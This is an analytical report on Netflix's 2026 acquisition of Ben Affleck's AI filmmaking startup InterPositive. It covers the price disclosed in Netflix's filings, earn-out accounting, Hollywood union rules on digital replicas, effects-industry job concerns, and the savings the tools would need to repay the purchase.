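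Netflix was very probably negotiating for InterPositive while it still expected to own Warner. That would make commercial sense, because tools that save money on each production are worth more to a company with more productions, and Warner would have added a major film studio and one of the largest television studios in the United States. The timing counts against the idea that Netflix bought InterPositive to make up for losing Warner. It doesn't show whether the two sides settled the final price before or after Netflix knew it would receive the $2.8 billion fee.

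### Paramount completes the purchase

Paramount took just over seven months to close its deal. Warner's shareholders approved it in April, and in June the US Justice Department said it would not intervene. But in July, 12 states led by California sued to block the merger, arguing that it would "extinguish competition" in Hollywood.

The states settled in September. *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Paramount agreed in return to release 30 films in cinemas in each of the next two years and 32 in each of the three after that. If it falls short, it has to pay $30 million for each missing film and sell its interest in the Miramax studio. Only half of the films have to be its own productions or co-productions. Paramount also has to spend at least $1.5 billion more on American film production over five years. Critics called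 the settlement toothless, but a federal judge approved it on 30 September.

The deal closed on 6 October, less than a week after the ticking fee began to run. Paramount paid $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, with backing from investors in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The merged company is called Skydance. David Ellison, who led Paramount, runs it with Ynon Kreiz, the former head of the toy company Mattel.

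Skydance's first results since combining with Warner give Netflix some reason to be glad it stopped bidding. On 9 November Skydance (2026) told shareholders that it expected Warner's films to underperform in the last quarter of the year. It aims to save at least $6 billion a year within three years and does not expect to reduce its debt to its target level until the end of 2029. The company has $87 billion of gross debt, and its shares fell 8.7% after the results, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026). Netflix had $14.4 billion of debt at the end of March.

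Netflix would have owned the same disappointing films if it had won. But one weak quarter in cinemas is a poor measure of the long-term value of HBO or the Warner library, and some of Skydance's debt comes from buying the cable networks, which Netflix never wanted.

### Roku and Lionsgate

Netflix kept trying to buy companies rather than going back to building everything itself. By June it had reportedly bid for Roku, whose TV streaming platform has more than 100 million subscribers, and lost again.

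Semafor's *Netflix wades into the M&A game*, the source of the report, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. One suggested Netflix had offered less than the $160 a share that Roku accepted from Fox. Others said a sale to Netflix would have raised harder competition questions, because Netflix competes with Disney's streaming services and Comcast's Peacock, which reach viewers through Roku. Roku declined to comment.

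Fox announced on 15 June that it would buy Roku for about $22 billion including debt, as Bloomberg Government's *Fox to Buy Roku at $22 Billion Value in Streaming Video Push* (2026) reported. Roku's shareholders would get $96.00 in cash and 0.9693 of a Fox share for each Roku share (James, Ranjha and Reynolds, 2026).

The evidence for Netflix's Roku bid is thinner than the number of articles about it suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Netflix Is Reportedly Eyeing Lionsgate After Losing Roku Bid To Fox* (2026), for instance, repeats Semafor's account without confirming it. Semafor also reported that Netflix was one of several media companies interested in Lionsgate, the studio behind *The Hunger Games*. Netflix denied being interested, according to SentiSense's *Netflix Loses Roku Bid to Fox and Denies Lionsgate Interest*, but this is an aggregator's summary and so is also weak evidence.

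The Roku bid is at least consistent with what Netflix's managers were saying. In April they told shareholders that "selective" acquisitions remained a higher priority than buybacks, and Semafor reports that Sarandos said pursuing Warner had made the company more eager for large deals. If Netflix offered anything close to Fox's price, it was ready to spend more than 30 times what it had paid for InterPositive, and considerably more than the cash it had at the end of March, including the $2.8 billion fee.

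## March 2026: the terms of the sale and the reaction to it

Netflix announced the purchase of InterPositive on Thursday 5 March 2026 in a written statement and a five-minute video, without giving a price. Affleck appeared in the video with Elizabeth Stone, who runs product and technology at Netflix, and Bela Bajaria, who runs content. Much of the announcement consists of reassurance. Hollywood's actors were in contract talks with the studios at the time, and Deadline called anything touching AI and production "a third rail", according to The Next Web.

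### What Netflix announced

Everyone at InterPositive was to join Netflix, with Affleck as a senior adviser. Netflix would offer the tools to its creative partners but did not intend to sell them, according to Variety India's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive*. Netflix also said it would not share them with rival production companies, according to The Express Tribune's *Between a bot and a hard place*, which draws on interviews by the technology publication Rest of World. Affleck looked forward to "providing the broader creative community with access to what we build", though he may have meant only people who work for Netflix.

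Netflix did not define "creative partners". A director with a Netflix film counts, but outside firms do much of the effects work. The Express Tribune notes that Netflix had not said whether effects studios in India, South Korea or Latin America would qualify. Access could let those studios do the same work in fewer hours, but if they are excluded, Netflix could do some of that work itself.

Netflix confirmed that InterPositive had 16 employees, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg had first reported "about a dozen." Reporters could name only a few of them. TheWrap identified the chief creative technologist as Joe Penna, a film director who had worked at Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It also identified Wes Palmer, who had moved to InterPositive the previous July from Eyeline, Netflix's effects unit.

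Netflix put the team into Eyeline. Stone told TheWrap that InterPositive did not yet have "a fully complete and ready to go tool for every production" and that the technology still needed work. Its unfinished state is relevant to how Netflix structured the payment.

Affleck seems to have approached Netflix first. Deadline, as cited by The Next Web, reported that the deal grew out of a conversation he started with Netflix executives in the autumn of 2025. That was months before Netflix received the Warner termination fee, and perhaps before it signed the Warner agreement in December. The timing supports the view that Netflix's interest in InterPositive had nothing to do with the fee.

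### Affleck's job and his other business with Netflix

Netflix gave Affleck's title but did not say what he would do, how much of his time the job would take, how long it would last or what it would pay. Willkie (2026), the law firm that represented Affleck and InterPositive in the sale, confirmed the role but gave no terms.

Two of the missing details affect what the company cost. Any pay Affleck gets for advising Netflix would be on top of what he received as a seller. If part of his share of the sale depends on his staying, that part is payment for future work, even if journalists report the whole sum as the price of InterPositive.

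The publicly visible part of his work is advocacy. He presented the tools in Netflix's video, and at Bloomberg's Screentime conference that autumn he described his use of AI in *Animals* as "ethical", according to The A.V. Club. Nobody has said whether this advocacy is one of his duties.

Affleck also makes films for Netflix. *The Rip*, a thriller in which he and Matt Damon play Miami narcotics officers, came out in January 2026 and had 112 million views by early March, according to Hypebeast's *Ben Affleck and Matt Damon's Production Company Artists Equity Signs First-Look Deal*. He directed *Animals* and stars in it with Kerry Washington, Gillian Anderson and Steven Yeun.

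Earlier in the week of the InterPositive announcement, Netflix signed a multiyear "first-look" agreement with Artists Equity, the production company that Affleck and Damon founded with the investor Gerry Cardinale. Such an agreement gives a distributor the first chance to take a producer's new projects, and the producer can usually offer elsewhere any that the distributor declines. The Netflix agreement covers films made for streaming, while Sony Pictures keeps a separate arrangement for cinema releases. World Screen's *Netflix Inks First-Look Deal with Artists Equity* reports that Dan Lin, Netflix's head of film, praised Affleck and Damon for creating opportunities rather than waiting for them.

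Cardinale also founded RedBird Capital Partners, the firm that originally backed InterPositive. Within a few days, Netflix made an agreement with Affleck and Cardinale's film company, Artists Equity, and bought a technology company that Affleck had founded with money from Cardinale's firm. Either side could have conceded something in one deal to get more from the other. There is no evidence that this happened, and neither Netflix nor Artists Equity has published the terms of the film agreement. Still, the price of InterPositive may reflect more than the value of its software, because Netflix had other reasons to want a good relationship with Affleck.

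### "As much as $600 million"

The first figure came on 11 March, six days after the announcement, when Bloomberg Government carried a Bloomberg report that Netflix would pay "as much as $600 million" for InterPositive. The report's sources, people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the terms were private, said that the actual cash price was lower and that the owners would earn more if InterPositive met certain performance targets. Netflix had not disclosed any terms, and it declined to comment when TheWrap asked about the report.

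The $600 million was probably the most Netflix could end up paying. It consisted of a cash payment and an earn-out, a later payment the sellers would receive only if InterPositive met agreed targets. Bloomberg's sources did not say how large either part was, what the targets were or how long InterPositive had to meet them.

Earn-outs are common when the seller of a young company is more confident than the buyer that its product will work. The buyer pays part of the seller's price now and promises the rest if the seller turns out to be right. The arrangement suits a company whose tools Stone had just called incomplete.

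Sales and profit, the usual targets for an earn-out, would make little sense here because Netflix did not plan to sell the tools. More plausible targets would be technical, such as finishing a particular function, or based on how many productions used the tools. If so, Netflix would have considerable influence over whether the sellers got paid, because it decides how widely to introduce the tools on its own films and series.

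Other outlets dropped much of this detail when they repeated the story. TheWrap's *Netflix to Pay Up to $600 Million for Ben Affleck's AI Company* kept the limit in its headline and the targets in its text. FilmTake's *Netflix's $600 Million AI Bet on the Future of Film Production* explained the targets correctly, but its headline suggested that $600 million was the price. No Film School's *Ben Affleck's AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* used the past tense and the full amount in its headline, then wrote "up to $600 million" a few lines later. The same site also called the deal "Ben Affleck's $600M Bet on AI", although Affleck was being paid. Bounding Into Comics' *Is There Good and Bad AI?* dropped both the limit and the word "reportedly", and its headline gave the price as $600 million.

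Other outlets ignored Bloomberg's report. On 27 March, more than two weeks after it appeared, Winston (2026), in *Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix*, still described the price as undisclosed, and Netflix had indeed not disclosed it. By October the press had a more accurate figure. Fore (2026), in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*, gave the $587 million from Netflix's accounts.

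### Whose jobs

Some people in the industry liked the deal. Bryn Mooser, who runs the AI studio Asteria, told TheWrap it was "a good move" because film-makers trust Affleck. But the directors Affleck was addressing are not the people most likely to lose work to the tools.

InterPositive's tools do tasks such as clean-up and relighting, which junior effects artists often do. Mohsin Kazi, a compositing supervisor at the effects firm DNEG (compositing combines separately filmed or generated layers into one picture), told Rest of World that the biggest impact would be at entry level, where artists "traditionally learn by doing". If software does the simple shots, a studio may still need senior artists to judge the results, but it will have fewer junior artists learning to become senior ones.

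Much of this work is in Asia. Joseph Bell, who compiles a global survey of the effects workforce, estimates that India does more than 90% of Hollywood's rotoscoping, which is tracing shapes frame by frame so that artists can put things behind or in front of them. Cutting the stuntwoman out of a soundstage shot to put a street behind her is rotoscoping, and InterPositive lists background replacement among its functions. Bell expects AI to take over rotoscoping but said that it had not yet eliminated the jobs.

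The figures that critics cite show an industry under strain, without showing how much of the strain comes from AI:

- A study commissioned by the Animation Guild and other labour groups surveyed 300 people in the entertainment industry. About 75% of executives said they were already using AI to remove, reduce or consolidate jobs in 2023, and the study estimated that the United States could lose up to 118,500 positions within three years. That is a forecast, from a study paid for by unions with a stake in the result.
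- Los Angeles County lost 41,000 film and television jobs in three years, a quarter of the total. Those years included the 2023 strikes and a fall in the number of productions.
- Technicolor, a large effects company, shut its Indian operations and left about 3,000 workers unpaid. The Express Tribune says this happened weeks before the InterPositive sale, but it also dates the closure to February 2025, more than a year earlier, and blames the company's debt.

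Netflix's executives answered in general terms. Stone said that innovation should "empower storytellers, not replace them", and Bajaria said that new tools should not replace "the work of writers, directors, actors, and crews". Bajaria's statement offers more to effects artists, who might count as crew but are not usually called storytellers. Neither promised to preserve a specific number of jobs or to keep buying the same amount of outside work. Netflix did not respond when Rest of World asked about its international post-production workforce.

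Affleck has been blunter. At the CNBC conference in 2024, he said AI would "disintermediate" the more laborious and costly parts of film-making, meaning that productions would need fewer people to do them. The Next Web pointed out that people are currently paid to do that work. Fore reports that by October 2026 he was calling predictions of mass job losses propaganda and saying that "more people technically are being employed". Both statements could be true if cheaper effects led studios to make many more films.

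Kimberly Owczarski, who teaches film and television at Texas Christian University, told Rest of World it seemed unlikely that they would, given how far the number of productions has fallen around the world. Netflix is a partial exception, since it planned to spend about 10% more on content in 2026. On 12 March it also opened a 32,000-square-foot Eyeline studio in Hyderabad for what it calls "generative virtual effects". Some of the new work may therefore go to India as well, though not necessarily to the same people.

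IATSE, the union that represents Hollywood's technical workers, told NPR that it does not comment on mergers and acquisitions, according to Michigan Public. Its members include camera operators, lighting technicians and script supervisors.

### Whose footage, and whose face

Critics of AI in Hollywood also object to how developers get their training material, an objection Affleck could answer better than most. InterPositive said it had used no public assets or copy-protected material to train its model, according to TheWrap, which contrasted this with companies that scrape whatever they can find. But Affleck later said the company had built on open models, and InterPositive's claim doesn't cover the material used to train those.

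The second part of the answer was that each production trains its own version, which Stone said lets a creator adjust shots "using their own production's data". InterPositive also used its soundstage footage for training, so TheWrap overstated this when it reported that the company trains its model solely on the dailies of one film or series. Still, if Netflix keeps each production's version separate, a director's lighting should not turn up in someone else's series.

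"Their own" is a loose description, however. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a guide the actors' union wrote for its members, explains that the employer legally owns all the material created from an actor's work on a film. The dailies usually belong to the studio or production company rather than the director. Affleck's phrase "your own model" describes who uses the model, and perhaps who decides what it does, but gives little indication of who can keep it after the film is finished.

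Affleck tried to reassure actors by saying that the tool understands a character only because it is "trained on the character that the actor has already built". He meant that the software imposes nothing foreign on a performance, but actors could equally object to the statement because it means that their performances are training data. Netflix did not mention performers' consent in its announcement, although its August 2025 rules already required consent to replace or create a performance.

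The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* argues that the real dispute in Hollywood is over control: who owns the data, who licenses an actor's likeness and who gets paid when a digital version does the acting. It distinguishes between generators such as Sora, production tools and synthetic performances, and says most of the public anger is directed at the generators. InterPositive is mainly a production tool, but it overlaps with the other two categories when it supplies a missing shot of an actor.

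### Affleck's silence

The Ankler was harsher about Affleck himself, writing that while Hollywood stars signed open letters against AI, he "was building an AI company". Winston describes a growing online backlash but relies mostly on The Ankler's Instagram post as evidence, so the size of the backlash is hard to judge.

In January 2026, two months before the sale, Affleck told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he did not think AI would be able to "write anything meaningful" or make films "from whole cloth". Bounding Into Comics complained that he had left his own company out of his public criticism of AI. His opinions were consistent with his product, since someone can believe that AI writes badly but removes wires from footage well. But the complaint about disclosure is fair, because his audience took him for a film-maker with no stake in the subject. When he criticised AI companies for overselling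 what their models could do, he was also criticising businesses that competed with his own for Hollywood's attention.

Fast Company's *Inside the acquisition of the Ben Affleck's AI company by Netflix* (2026) quotes Affleck's reply to the sceptics: "I understand the skepticism because I share it." He said he had worried that generative AI would develop "outside of the ecosystem of filmmakers and artists". That worry explains why he started the company but not why he kept quiet about it for four years, though start-ups often work in secret for ordinary commercial reasons.

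Affleck had also signed on to the Creators Coalition on AI, a group founded in late 2025 that hundreds of people in the industry joined. His membership was compatible with owning InterPositive, because the coalition describes its position as "not a full rejection of AI" and asks for "responsible, human-centered innovation". It is not publicly known whether he told the other members about the company.

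### What the writers and actors agreed

Netflix negotiates with the Hollywood unions through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, opened its talks on 9 February and paused them on 15 March, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The InterPositive announcement came in the fourth week of those talks. The studios then turned to the writers, who reached a surprise agreement after roughly three weeks, according to PBS's *Screenwriters union reaches four-year tentative agreement with Hollywood studios*. The actors resumed talks on 27 April and settled on 2 May. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of votes were for ratifying their contract.

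The writers' contract barely affects InterPositive. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the agreement runs to 1 May 2030, keeps the AI protections from 2023 and adds one duty. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot veto it. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

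The actors got much more, and some of the terms seem almost designed for film-specific models. The details below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which is an outline for agents. The full contract would govern any dispute.

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a particular performer. Studios used to make one by scanning the performer, who would therefore know about it. Under the 2023 rules, an employer needs the performer's consent to use a replica and in most cases has to pay more. The 2026 agreement recognises that studios can now make a replica from the film's own footage, and applies the same protections to these "no scan" replicas.

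An exception covers alterations that stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new agreement narrows it by counting a script only if the performer received it on or before the last day of shooting the scene.

Suppose the missing close-up in the balcony scene shows the stuntwoman's face rather than her hand, and a film-specific model generates it from the dailies. If her script had her scream as she falls, Netflix could argue that the close-up stays within the script and needs no further consent. Netflix could not argue this if a writer added the scream during editing. The outline does not make clear whether a shot that nobody filmed can count as an "alteration", and the union might well dispute that it can.

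Consent is also weaker protection than it sounds, because a producer can refuse to hire someone who does not agree to a replica. SAG-AFTRA confirmed this in answers to members' questions about the 2023 contract. Day players mostly can't bargain over this condition the way a star can.

The contract has separate rules for "synthetics", generated figures that pass for human performers in roles for which the producer hired nobody. Producers agreed to use a synthetic in place of a human only if it brings "significant additional value", and to notify the union and bargain first. If they break these terms, an arbitrator can award more than the performer's lost pay. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the parties did not define "significant additional value". The lack of a definition could affect the 70% saving on background actors and stand-ins that Affleck projected in his 2024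 patent filing, if a generated face in a crowd counts as a role.

| Use of the tools | What the 2026 actors' agreement appears to require |
|---|---|
| Removing a wire or replacing a wall | Nothing, if the performance stays the same |
| Relighting a performer's face | Probably no new consent, if the performance stays as recorded |
| Generating a missing shot of a performer | Replica rules apply even without a scan; new consent if the shot goes beyond the script the performer had |
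| Generating people nobody hired | Notice and bargaining, if they fill human roles |
| Training a model on the dailies inside Netflix | No notice to the union |

Training is the largest gap, because a producer has to notify SAG-AFTRA only when it licenses performances, for compensation, to an unaffiliated company that uses them to train a generative AI system commercially available to the public. Netflix owns InterPositive and does not sell its tools, so training on its own dailies falls outside this clause. The purchase probably made little difference, because a studio that hired an independent InterPositive would have been paying for a service, not earning money from a licence.

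The agreement also bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. If the actors strike again, Netflix could still remove wires from finished scenes, but it could not generate an actor's missing shots if doing so required the actor's consent.

None of these terms protects the effects artists who now remove wires from shots. Effects artists in India and South Korea who work for the same studios have no comparable union. Kazi said the artists were discussing AI "mostly informally", within teams and among friends.

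## April to July 2026: the price in Netflix's accounts

Six weeks after announcing the purchase of InterPositive, Netflix disclosed a price but did not name the company it had bought. In Note 6 of its 10-Q for January to March, dated 17 April 2026, Netflix reported completing one acquisition in March for about $587 million, "consisting of cash consideration". The rest of the note is about Warner Bros. and the termination fee.

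### Identifying the company

Readers have to infer that the $587 million bought InterPositive, but the inference is very strong. Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), released a day earlier, reported that the company had acquired InterPositive during the quarter and mentioned no other completed purchase.

The cash flow statement is even better evidence. Netflix spent $585.7 million on all acquisitions between January and March and nothing in the following three months, according to its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). If Netflix had spent the $587 million on another company, it would have paid almost nothing for InterPositive, contradicting Bloomberg's report of a price near $600 million. It would also have made one of its largest purchases ever in the same month without anyone noticing.

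It is normal for the accounts not to name InterPositive, because US accounting rules require a buyer to give details of an acquisition only if it is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor's decisions. The price was about 1% of Netflix's total assets, which were $61.0 billion at the end of March.

### Published in April, reported in July

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the figure in April. Neither "InterPositive" nor "Affleck" appears in Note 6, and the $2.8 billion fee in the same note was the obvious news. The purchase also had almost no effect on the results that Netflix asks investors to watch. A buyer records what it acquires as an asset, not an expense, so the price did not reduce operating income. It did not reduce free cash flow either, because that measure excludes acquisitions.

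On 16 July, Fortune (2026) still described the purchase as "reportedly for up to $600 million". Netflix's next 10-Q came out a day later and repeated the sentence about the March acquisition. This time The Hollywood Reporter reported it, and other outlets followed within days.

Several reports got the history wrong. The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026) presented the July filing as "ending months of speculation", although the figure had been public for three months. TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* reported the purchase as newly completed, although Netflix had completed it in March. mxdwn Movies' *Netflix Pays $587 Million To Purchase Ben Affleck's AI Firm InterPositive* (2026) dated the first news of the deal to June instead of 5 March. Gray (2026), in *Ben Affleck's big payday*, came closest, noting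 that the price was already in the first-quarter 10-Q, but misdated that filing to May.

### How an earn-out affects the purchase price

TechRadar also wrote that the filing confirmed Bloomberg's figure, which is only roughly true. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI Firm* (2026) had reported a smaller cash payment plus an earn-out tied to performance targets. If Netflix could pay at most $600 million and paid $587 million in March, only $13 million was left for the targets. This is about 2% of the total, which seems small for an incentive.

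The accounting rules for earn-outs help narrow down what else Netflix might owe. Under Topic 805, the US standard on business combinations, a buyer estimates the value of an earn-out on the day the deal closes, before knowing whether the sellers will reach their targets, and includes that estimate in the purchase price.

Suppose a buyer promises the sellers $50 million if they finish a tool within two years, and thinks they have a 60% chance. The expected payment is $30 million, which the buyer discounts by, say, 5% a year to about $27 million because the money is two years away. The purchase price includes this $27 million before the buyer has paid any of it, and stays the same whether or not the sellers succeed. If they succeed, the buyer pays them $50 million, having reported the other $23 million as an expense by then. If they fail, the buyer reports a gain.

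However, if a seller would lose the money by leaving the job, accountants have to treat the payment as wages for future work, even if the contract calls it part of the price. The reasoning is that the seller has to keep working to earn it. In the example, none of the $50 million would count towards the purchase price. The buyer would instead record about $25 million a year in staff costs for two years, as long as it expected the sellers to reach the target.

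Netflix's figures leave very little room for an earn-out of the first kind. If Netflix rounded the purchase price to the nearest million, the exact price was at most $587.5 million, which is $1.8 million more than the cash it paid out that quarter. Even this gap may not be a deferred payment, because companies normally subtract the acquired company's cash when they report acquisition spending, and InterPositive could easily have had a million dollars or so. Such an earn-out could still exist if Netflix thought the targets were so hard to reach that the promise was worth almost nothing.

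Payments that depend on staying at Netflix could be much larger, because they would not appear in Note 6 at all. Variety India, summarising Bloomberg's report, wrote that the money would go to Affleck and InterPositive's investors. But an investment firm is not a Netflix employee and could not be paid for staying, so its share of any later payment would have to be included in the purchase price, which has almost no room for it. If Netflix has promised a substantial further sum, it is probably for people who went to work there, such as Affleck or the engineers.

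Outsiders could not find such a sum elsewhere in the accounts either. It would probably be included in technology and development costs, which were $1.01 billion between April and June, $183 million more than a year earlier. Spread over two years, $50 million would add about $6 million a quarter to those costs.

Netflix had paid almost all of the $587 million by the end of March. "Cash consideration" means only that Netflix did not pay in its own shares. Buyers can pay earn-outs in cash too, and the filing does not rule out further payments to the people who joined Netflix. SentiSense therefore read too much into the filing when it concluded that Netflix had made an all-cash purchase "rather than a structure weighted toward performance earnouts".

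Another possible explanation is that Bloomberg's sources rounded the figure up or had seen an earlier version of the terms, but the accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

### What Netflix has not disclosed

Affleck received part of the $587 million, though headlines about his "payday" can suggest he received all of it. Every 10% of the proceeds would be worth $58.7 million before tax. His share of the company is not known, and it might not equal his share of the money, because investors in start-ups often have the right to get their investment back before anyone else is paid, and employees often hold options.

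Netflix and the sellers have also not disclosed:

- how much investors put into InterPositive, and whether it ever had any revenue
- any further payments that depend on targets or on staying at Netflix
- what Netflix pays Affleck as a senior adviser
- how Netflix divided the purchase price between InterPositive's technology and everything else

The last of these would be the best guide to what Netflix thought it was buying. After an acquisition, the buyer estimates the value of everything it can identify separately, which here would include the patents, the software and perhaps the soundstage footage, and records the rest of the price as goodwill. Goodwill includes the value of a skilled team, because accounting rules do not let a company list its staff as an asset. If most of the $587 million was goodwill, Netflix paid mainly for the people and for benefits it expected later, rather than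 for work InterPositive had already done, such as its software and footage.

Netflix's balance sheet does not separate the two. "Other non-current assets" rose by $627 million in the first quarter, about as much as one would expect after a purchase of this size, but that line also includes office leases and much else.

According to the note, Netflix accounted for the deal as a "business combination". Accounting rules do not allow this if nearly all the value lies in a single asset or a group of similar assets, so Netflix must have concluded that it was getting more than a set of patents.

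Future accounts may not show whether the purchase was a success. A company must write down goodwill if the part of the business it belongs to becomes worth less than its value in the books. Netflix reports its whole business as one segment. If it also tests goodwill that way, the comparison will cover the entire company. At the average price Netflix paid for its own shares in March, the company was worth nearly $400 billion, against about $31 billion of shareholders' equity in the accounts. InterPositive's tools could therefore fail completely without Netflix having to write off any of the goodwill, although it might have to write down the software.

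### How large the price was

The $587 million price works out to about $36.7 million for each of InterPositive's 16 employees, or nearly $49 million each using Bloomberg's original figure of "about a dozen." This measure is crude because Netflix also got patents, trained models and eight months of footage. Still, $587 million would pay 16 engineers $1 million a year for more than 36 years, so the price had little to do with the cost of hiring people.

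The price was small compared with Netflix's business. It was 4.8% of revenue for January to March, or 11 days of content spending at that quarter's rate. Between April and June, Netflix spent eight times as much buying back its shares.

Among Netflix's acquisitions, though, it was one of the largest. daily.dev's *Netflix may have paid $600 million for Ben Affleck’s AI startup* suggests that it could rank second, behind the Roald Dahl Story Company at about $700 million. The ranking is uncertain because Netflix did not announce what it paid for Scanline or Animal Logic. Unlike InterPositive, which had no product on the market, the Dahl company had decades of book sales from which a buyer could estimate future income.

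The prices other technology companies have paid for small AI teams vary so widely that they are a poor guide. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million to license Inflection AI's models and hire most of its roughly 70 employees, or about $9 million per employee. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in shares for io, a start-up the designer Jony Ive had co-founded to make AI devices. io had about 55 employees, so the price was nearly $120 million per employee. InterPositive's price per employee lies between the two.

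Neither deal closely matches Netflix's purchase. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which carried on as a separate company. OpenAI paid with its own shares, which had no public market price, while Netflix paid cash. The comparison shows that buyers were willing to pay tens of millions of dollars per person when they thought a team had a head start, but it is not evidence that the teams were worth the price.

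### What it would take to repay the price

Netflix has not published a forecast of how much InterPositive's tools will save. To recover the $587 million price over five years, ignoring interest, the tools would need to save about $117 million a year.

The saving needed is 0.6% of Netflix's content spending, at $19.4 billion a year, and 1.5% of its amortisation of the titles it produced, at $7.7 billion a year. Both annual figures are amounts from the first-quarter accounts multiplied by four. Amortisation spreads the cost of a film over the period in which people watch it, instead of counting it all as an expense at once.

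This is too generous to Netflix, since a dollar saved in 2031 is worth less than a dollar paid in 2026. To allow for that, let P be the price, r the annual discount rate and n the number of years. If the savings are equal and arrive at the end of each year, the amount needed annually is:

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

| Discount rate | Saving needed each year | Share of content spending | Share of produced-title amortisation |
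|---|---|---|---|
| None | $117 million | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 5% | $136 million | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 10% | $155 million | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 15% | $175 million | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The 5% rate is close to what Netflix pays to borrow. In August 2024 it issued ten-year bonds at 4.9% and thirty-year bonds at 5.4%. But a buyer of unfinished software should demand a higher return than Netflix's lenders, who get their interest whether or not the tools work. A rate of 10% or 15% is more reasonable, though choosing within that range is a matter of judgement.

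Delay affects the required saving more than the discount rate does, and the tools were unfinished when Netflix bought them. At a 10% rate, they have to save $155 million a year for Netflix to recover its money in five years. If they save nothing in the first year, that rises to $204 million in each of the remaining four. All these figures are net of running costs, so if staff and computing cost $30 million a year, for example, the tools have to save that much more.

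Neither of the two bases is exact. Content spending is too broad, because it includes licence fees and live sport. The amortisation of produced titles excludes licensed material, which made up more than half of all content amortisation in the first quarter. But it may also leave out some series that outside studios make for Netflix under licence, where the tools could be useful. It also reflects past spending on titles already released, while the tools can only affect titles still in production. Netflix had $10.0 billion in unfinished productions at the end of March, up from $9.2 billion three months before.

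A more serious problem is that both bases include writers' and actors' pay, locations and all other production costs. The tools mostly affect post-production, and Netflix does not report what it spends on that. If post-production and effects made up 15% of the cost of its own titles, they would cost about $1.2 billion a year. The tools would then have to save 10% of that to repay the price without interest, or 13% at a 10% discount rate. If the share were 25%, they would have to save 6% or 8%. These shares are guesses, but they show why repaying the price would be harder than "0.6% of content spending" suggests.

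For Netflix to recover the $587 million price in five years, InterPositive's tools would have to save it more each year than the value of its contract with the effects firm DNEG, which is roughly $100 million a year.

The $7 million saving that Affleck projected for an example production in his 2024 patent filing makes the target look much more achievable. If each production saved that much, Netflix would need 17 a year to repay the price without interest, or 22 at a 10% discount rate. It makes far more than 22 titles a year. But much of the projected saving came from extras and sets, not from the clean-up and relighting that Netflix has promoted. If the real saving is a tenth of his estimate, Netflix would need about 170 productions of that size a year, even without interest.

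Netflix might also use the tools to get more for the same money. In April it told shareholders that better tools could make its content spending "even more impactful", but it did not promise to spend less. A production that saves $700,000 on wire removal may spend it on a bigger battle scene. If viewers liked the result and kept their subscriptions, InterPositive would have been worth buying, although content spending and amortisation would not fall. Even Netflix would have trouble measuring that return, because it would have to estimate how many subscribers stayed because of better shots.

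## April to December 2026: what Netflix has done with the tools

Netflix first explained the InterPositive purchase to investors on 16 April 2026, six weeks after announcing it. In that day's letter to shareholders, Netflix (2026) said it wanted to offer its creators "a broader set of GenAI tools". When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked for more detail on the earnings call, Ted Sarandos answered that InterPositive's technology was proprietary and made specifically for film-making, unlike other AI video software, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). He said that film-makers who had spent time with the tools were interested, and that "real momentum" was building around adoption.

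Sarandos did not say how many film-makers had tried the tools or name a production using them. He was talking to investors about a company Netflix had just bought, and he called its ownership "very new" in the same answer. In March, Elizabeth Stone had said that InterPositive did not yet have a finished tool for every production, so "adoption" in mid-April probably meant little more than trials.

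Greg Peters, the other chief executive, said Netflix chooses to develop generative AI itself where it has large amounts of unusual data and where the technology can improve large products or processes. He counted film production among these areas, along with recommendations and advertising. That is a sensible reason to own a company whose models need dailies, but it doesn't show that the purchase has produced a benefit.

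### A cost in the January forecast

Netflix's January forecast for 2026 included $275 million of costs related to acquisitions. On the April call, Spencer Neumann, the chief financial officer, said that part of this was for InterPositive, a purchase Netflix had not yet announced when it made the forecast. Netflix was therefore planning the purchase more than a month before it received the Warner termination fee.

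Neumann also said these costs went through operating expenses and reduced the operating margin. The purchase price itself is not an operating expense, so he probably meant costs such as lawyers' fees, the team's pay, any retention payments, or the gradual write-off of the software. All of these except the write-off would come on top of the $587 million. He did not split the $275 million between InterPositive and Warner, so that figure is only an upper limit on what Netflix expected InterPositive to add to its expenses in 2026.

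### Where "300 titles" comes from

In its shareholder letter of 16 July, Netflix (2026) said that about 300 of its titles had used "GenAI workflows" so far that year, and that post-production accounted for the largest share of the work. Sarandos repeated the figure on the call that day. Fortune wrote that the bulk of the work was in post-production, but Netflix had said only that post-production had the largest share, which could be well under half.

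Netflix did not say what counts as a workflow or how much AI use puts a title on the list. It described use at every stage from first concepts to delivery, and on the call Sarandos mentioned set references and shot planning as well as visual effects. If the balcony scene belonged to a Netflix series, the series could count because a designer generated pictures of possible balconies before one was built, even if no AI image reached the screen. It could also count because a model generated the missing close-up of the stuntwoman's hand. "Delivery" might include subtitles, for which Netflix was already using AI in January.

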